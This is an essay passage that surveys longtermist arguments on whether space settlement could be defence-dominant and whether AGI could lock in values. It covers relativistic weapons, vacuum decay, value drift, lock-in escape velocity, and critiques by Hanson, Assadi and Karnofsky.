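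### The case for striking first

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Colder Wars* that pre-emptive strikes in space are close to inevitable. He compares space war with the early nuclear age, when some people wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union before it could build up its arsenal. A first strike was tempting because it could come from many directions, arrive almost without warning, defeat any defence and destroy its target. Branwen thinks all of this is even truer in space, where an enemy could push asteroids and comets out of their orbits or accelerate them from another star system. Blowing one up at the last moment doesn't help much, since the fragments keep going.

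His worst case is a moon travelling close to the speed of light, but the energy needed is a serious obstacle. Accelerating Neptune's moon Triton to even half the speed of light would take the sun's entire output for about 25,000 years. Accelerating Halley's Comet to the same speed would take about two and a half hours of that output, so a civilisation with a full Dyson swarm could launch comets this fast.

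*Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, which discusses asteroids and comets as weapons for states on Earth, gives two reasons why a defender might stop such an attack. If someone can steer an asteroid towards a target, others can probably steer it away, and they only have to make it miss. Natural asteroids also move slowly relative to the distances they must cover, so an alert defender has time to respond. Branwen's answer is that an asteroid could carry lasers to shoot at whatever tried to deflect it. But he concedes that defenders would beat any plausible fleet of ships, and says it is "not clear" who would win a fight over an asteroid. He is also considering attacks on people on a planet, whereas a single impact could not destroy a settlement of machines scattered around a star.

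Branwen's point that victims might not know whom to blame is harder to answer. Nuclear deterrence works partly because investigators can trace a bomb to the country that made it. A comet from the victim's own outer solar system would not show who sent it, and an attacker could even steal a comet from one settler's system and throw it at another's. Everyone would know who was responsible in a war between two galaxies, but they might not in a galaxy with thousands of independent owners, so the threat of revenge would protect settlers there much less than the ability to survive an attack.

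Military writers also disagree about whether space favours attack. *In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz, 2025) argues that defenders in space lack concealment, fortified positions and nearby supply bases. Lawfare lists the usual reasons for thinking satellites are easy targets: their orbits are predictable, they are hard to hide, and the missiles that destroy them have cost much less than they do. The Space Review, by contrast, makes a case for resilience, which includes spreading a system over more satellites, protecting them and deceiving the enemy. The defenders Millidge describes use much the same methods on a larger scale.

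Kleitz's argument applies better to new settlements than to old ones. Satellites depend on factories on Earth, and a probe that has just reached another star has no factories. A mature settlement has its own fuel, mines and industry, the advantages that Kleitz finds missing in space. The argument is also a reason to worry about the race to build Dyson swarms around the sun, because rivals would be light-minutes apart and their collectors would follow predictable orbits.

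Some attackers would want to destroy territory rather than take it. In *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, Sandberg gives the example of a civilisation that cares only about preventing suffering and sees its neighbours causing it. It could have a moral reason to destroy their resources even at a large loss to itself. Wiblin replies that a long campaign would be visible across the universe and might bring in third parties, and that the attacker could often get what it wanted with smaller losses by negotiating. These objections are weaker if the attacker objects to its neighbour's existence rather than to a policy, or if the nearest third party is a million light years away. Destruction is also easier than conquest, because the attacker doesn't have to slow down, land or rebuild.

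Attackers may also have easier ways to win than physical invasion. Millidge leaves espionage, hacking and persuasion out of his analysis, although he expects computer security to favour defenders in the long run because encryption does. If he is wrong, an attacker might take over a star system's machines by radio and avoid almost all the drawbacks that make physical invasion unattractive. He also says his conclusions can't be relied on if wormholes or faster-than-light travel turn out to be possible.

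The most extreme possibility is vacuum decay, in which space would change to a lower-energy state and a bubble of destruction would spread at close to the speed of light. Nobody knows whether anyone could trigger it, though one participant in the longtermist debate puts the chance that someone could at around 40%. A reply to *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that most supposed threats to whole galaxies can either be defended against or rely on shaky physics. Vacuum decay wouldn't let anyone capture a star system, so it is compatible with defence-dominance in the narrow sense, but it would end the owners' hold on everything the bubble reached. A power with very little territory could also use the threat of it to demand more. Sandberg notes that the universe is expanding too fast for one bubble to reach all of it.

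## What AGI adds, and whether values would stay fixed

Settlers who can hold a star system forever may not keep the same values. They die, their children disagree with them, and living people change their minds. This unplanned change, called value drift, could completely replace the first owners' values even if no territory changed hands. In a footnote to the Forethought essay, MacAskill says he isn't claiming that defence-dominance alone would amount to lock-in, since ideas can spread without any shift in power or ownership. Lock-in would also require something that keeps the owners' values from changing, and his main candidate is AGI.

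History offers little precedent for this. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022) says the claim in MacAskill's book that history follows a pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity" is contentious. MacAskill answers such doubts by comparing history to a roulette wheel, which is wildly unpredictable while it spins, though the ball always comes to rest. The analogy shows only that constant change can end. Whether it does depends on what causes the change, and even the effect of death is uncertain. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But it also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged.

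### How AGI could keep values fixed

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They say much less about how likely anyone is to build such institutions.

The institution first has to store its goals without losing anything. A written constitution records too little. Readers of the Bible, for example, can't ask its authors about a new technology. A digital mind could answer such questions. It might be a detailed copy of a human brain, or an AGI that had spent a long time learning from the founders how their rules apply to hard cases. Computers can protect such a mind from errors by keeping several copies and correcting any bit that differs from the majority. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of getting a particular bit wrong between checks.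 With five copies, the chance that most of them are wrong is about 1 in 100,000, and with eleven it is about 1 in 2 billion. This only works if the errors are independent, so the institution has to keep the copies far enough apart that one disaster can't destroy them all.

AI systems then have to carry out the stored goals faithfully. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem. It could forbid anyone else from running more capable systems, so systems of roughly human ability would be enough, and it could check them by slow and expensive methods.

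Faithful systems might still drift, because an AI that runs a civilisation has to keep learning, and learning may change its goals. The proposed remedy is for the institution to start a fresh copy of the original mind whenever a hard case comes up, and tell it only what it needs to know. Since the briefing could bias the answer, several copies hear the evidence in different orders and then compare their conclusions. Copies of the original can also question newer systems and test their loyalty. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the United States Constitution. If some argument reliably made the copies disagree, a cautious institution could ban the argument, or even stop philosophy altogether. An incoherent set of values might then survive because nobody could discover the incoherence.

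The institution also has to prevent disruption from outside. It could spread its machines and records so widely that only a global catastrophe would destroy them all. Machines would survive most natural disasters because they don't need crops. To stop rebels, the institution could assign a loyal AI to watch every person, though Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think much less surveillance would probably be enough. It would mainly need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction and from leaving for unclaimed parts of space, where they could grow into rivals. If its own settlers already held everything within reach, it probably wouldn't need to stop people from leaving.

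The three researchers consider storage and protection from disruption the solid parts of the argument. They are less sure about faithful execution and drift, because they can't identify every way an AI's values might change. Leaving aliens aside, they still think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

However, the more the world has changed, the more a fresh copy of the original must learn before it can judge anything, and the more chances it has to drift while learning. An institution could avoid this by halting all progress, but if it did so too early, it would never develop the technology to leave Earth.

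### Colonies too distant to supervise

For complicated goals, *AGI and Lock-in* favours a central authority that can settle unclear cases for everyone, since separate interpreters might slowly come to disagree and end up in conflict. But because of the speed of light, an expedition in Andromeda would wait five million years for an answer to a question, so each expedition would have to bring its own copies of the original minds. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect this to work. If every colony's values are stable, each can stay true to the original ones without contact, and colonies that meet later can settle their differences by a procedure they all brought with them.

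If one colony settled each of the 4.1 billion galaxies in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, and each colony had a one-in-a-million chance of ever drifting from the founders' values, about 4,100 would drift. If space were defence-dominant, neither group could conquer the other, so the founders' values would still govern almost every galaxy.

That calculation assumes colonies drift independently. Every copy would share any flaw in the original design, so all the colonies might drift in the same direction. Timing also matters, because a colony that drifted early could send out its own probes and claim galaxies nobody else had reached.

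In the Forethought essay, MacAskill imagines the probes building radio telescopes to receive further instructions. The founders could then correct a colony that went wrong, but a coup at home could spread to every colony that obeyed the new rulers. Colonies that ignored all later messages would be safe from the coup, but nobody could correct their mistakes.

### Comparing the two routes

AGI could speed up settlement by designing and running the industry that builds the probes. It could also keep settlers' values stable. Either could happen without the other. People whose values keep changing might use AGI to settle space quickly, or AGI might fix the values of a civilisation that never leaves Earth.

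If AGI produced no hegemon, space settlement could make a division of power permanent. MacAskill points out that one country could use AGI to enforce a constitution within its own borders. Two countries could also sign a binding treaty if each could verify that the other's military and police AIs would obey it. A country's constitution would last only as long as the country kept its share of power, and that share might be much safer if countries settled separate star systems.

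| | Owners can hold their star systems | Owners cannot hold them |
|---|---|---|
| **AGI keeps values stable** | The division of space and each owner's values both last | Values last if one power dominates or a treaty prevents war |
| **Values drift** | The division lasts, but values change within each territory | Neither is likely to last |

A hegemon with stable AGI could therefore fix values without launching anything, and any colonies it founded later would only spread those values. The space route, by contrast, relies heavily on AGI. Without it, settlement would probably be far slower, because the probes need machines that can build an industry without human help. Technologies that end ageing or let parents choose their children's preferences might also fix settlers' values, but MacAskill expects AGI to bring these about too. *AGI and Lock-in* allows, however, that AI well below human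 level in some areas might be enough.

If nothing kept values stable, space settlement could still determine who owned what. It could also scatter humanity so widely that it never again acted as one, which might make the future predictably worse. But the division of ownership would matter less, because if nobody can predict what each group's distant descendants will value, it is hard to say why a galaxy would be better owned by one group's descendants than another's. It would then be hard to meet MacAskill's third condition for persistent path-dependence, a predictable change in the future's expected value.

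### Earth, the Solar System or the stars

One participant in the longtermist debate guesses that about 70% of the long-term future depends on who gains control of Earth, 30% on who controls the sun's energy through a Dyson swarm, and almost nothing on the race to other stars. These guesses imply that if control of Earth doesn't lock in values, control of the sun's energy almost certainly will. Even if the race to other stars accounted for one percentage point, control of the sun's energy would account for 29 of the remaining 30, or 97%. That is a lot of confidence for a forecast about a race between industries that don't exist, especially since a power with about 1% of the sun's output might still be able to launch probes to other galaxies.

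The estimate also gives almost no weight to the stage that MacAskill's mechanism relies on. Its author thinks lock-in is more or less ruled out if several powers compete for the galaxy, which makes sense only if lock-in means control by one power. Someone could accept that no single power will control the whole galaxy and still think the race to settle it matters enormously, because the resulting division of territory could last.

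Another participant suspects that growth on Earth alone would give one power a decisive advantage. There is plenty of room for it, since the sunlight that reaches Earth carries about 6,000 times as much power as humanity uses. Suppose that an economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size x, so that

dx/dt = kx²

and a rival starts with 80% of the leader's economy. By the time the leader has grown a thousandfold, the rival has grown only fivefold, and the leader is about 250 times as large. With ordinary exponential growth at equal rates, the leader would still be only 1.25 times as large. MacAskill also expects a small lead in an intelligence explosion to become decisive. But the model assumes that the rival can't copy the leader's technology, and that it doesn't attack while the two are still nearly equal.

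### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime wouldn't need all of this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders will very probably stay in power for ten years. They use the time to secure the next 20 years, then use those to secure the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", by analogy with the idea that people could live indefinitely once medicine extended their life expectancy faster than they aged. A footnote in the Forethought essay gives the chance of still being in power at time t as

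S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds)

where h is the risk of losing power at each moment. If h falls fast enough for its total over all time to be finite, the regime has some chance of lasting forever.

Doubling the length of each period isn't enough to keep the leaders in power forever. If they face a 5% risk of losing power in every period, they have about a 25% chance of still being in power after 27 periods, a little over a billion years, and that chance keeps falling towards zero. If the risk instead starts at 5% and halves with each period, their chance of lasting forever is about 90%. But even a 25% chance of lasting a billion years would matter greatly for MacAskill's argument.

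Space settlement could help such a regime by putting copies of its institutions where no single disaster could destroy them all, or undermine it by letting dissenters escape. The crucial moment might come well before either settlement or AGI. MacAskill thinks it is probably already possible to reach escape velocity, given how soon AGI may arrive.

His source for that timing was the forecasting site Metaculus, which in 2025 put the chance of AGI, under one definition, at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. If AGI arrives by 2100, these figures imply an 86% chance that it arrives by 2045. An intelligence explosion could start earlier, because it requires AI to automate only AI research, not all intellectual work.

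### Diversity, competition and inequality

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill compares the galaxy to an archipelago, "vast expanses of emptiness dotted with tiny pinpricks of warmth", and says that spreading to the stars would separate people again, which suggests that settlement would produce diversity. Populations on real islands grow apart because inheritance is imperfect and different traits succeed on each island. But settlements run by AGI could correct copying errors, and machines that use starlight and asteroids for energy and materials would face similar conditions in many places. Human settlers without such machines seem more likely to diverge as island populations do. Values could also stay fixed and still be diverse, if settlers started with different ones.

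Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would keep values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he points out that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely while their values change greatly, and that software changes and decays even though it doesn't age. He also doubts that an AGI would keep its values in a separate part of its mind that learning leaves alone. The mechanism in *AGI and Lock-in* doesn't depend on such a separation, and no firm has been able to consult an unaltered copy of its founder. Hanson's examples still matter wherever people remain in charge, because a later ruler who preferred the new values could stop consulting the original copies. He adds that any power from Earth would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years, which rules out permanent lock-in but leaves plenty of time for persistent path-dependence.

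Competition might also prevent anyone from choosing which values last. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but the same land could support more of them, so they tended to take it over. In space, settlers who used resources only to multiply might crowd out everyone who wanted those resources for something else.

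Assadi thinks a world government, strong coordination between powers or a strong defensive advantage could each prevent this. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of them, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no coordination, given no world government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither)

He doesn't argue for particular numbers. If each is 50%, the result is at least 12.5%, provided that humanity avoids extinction and an AI takeover.

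Defence-dominance could therefore protect values that competition would otherwise eliminate. Assadi suggests a possible precedent in the Andaman Islanders, who could keep hunting and gathering while farmers had no way to reach them. But a defensive advantage only protects territory that someone already holds. Competition would be fiercest in the race to claim territory, and defence might then preserve whatever values the race had rewarded. One reply, which Assadi traces to Shulman, is that settlers with any long-term goal could first expand as fast as possible, then pursue the goal once they were safe. Armstrong and Sandberg's figures support this reply, because a few hours of sunlight is a small sacrifice. Assadi is unsure whether people would be patient enough.

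In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky (2021) concedes that lock-in is a weak point in his argument that this may be the most important century in history, and he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". He thinks technology could stop ageing, generational change and natural disasters from causing instability, but he sees less reason to expect that it would stop societies from attacking each other. Attacks might end if one power got far ahead, if the major powers agreed to divide up the galaxy, or if space settlements proved easy to defend. Two of these possibilities involve space, which supports the idea that settlement could complete the lock-in that AGI begins.

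Karnofsky also argues that the century could be decisive without lock-in, if it determined whether the future would be fixed, ruled by competition or truly open. This broader claim, which may be right, does little to show that anyone's values would last. He also notes that an open society can always choose lock-in later, but may then be unable to reverse it. If scattered settlements each chose lock-in separately, the result could be billions of fixed societies with different values.

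Another critic objects that if AGI would lock in who owns space, it would presumably also lock in dictatorships, class divisions, racism and every company's market position. Nobody could correct all of these in the few years before AGI, the critic argues, so people should worry about AGI itself instead of space. The objection is partly fair. Bentham's Bulldog (2025) warns in *The Next Decades Will Plausibly Be Completely Insane*, a summary of Forethought's work, that explosive growth would give people who already own capital a disproportionate say in the future.

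But different inequalities need different mechanisms to last. Light years of empty space don't protect a company's market share, and a prejudice survives only if people keep it or build it into their successors. Almost all of space is also unowned, so dividing it more equally wouldn't require taking much from anyone. *How to make the future better* proposes delaying decisions about space. If people could do that, they wouldn't have to perfect the world before AGI arrives.

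Inequality might grow instead of staying fixed. A commenter on *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality* argues that, past a certain point, people who own more use their wealth to take from those who own less, sometimes legally, by paying for favourable laws. Defence-dominance could stop one star system from seizing another, but it would not protect people living in a system that someone else owns.
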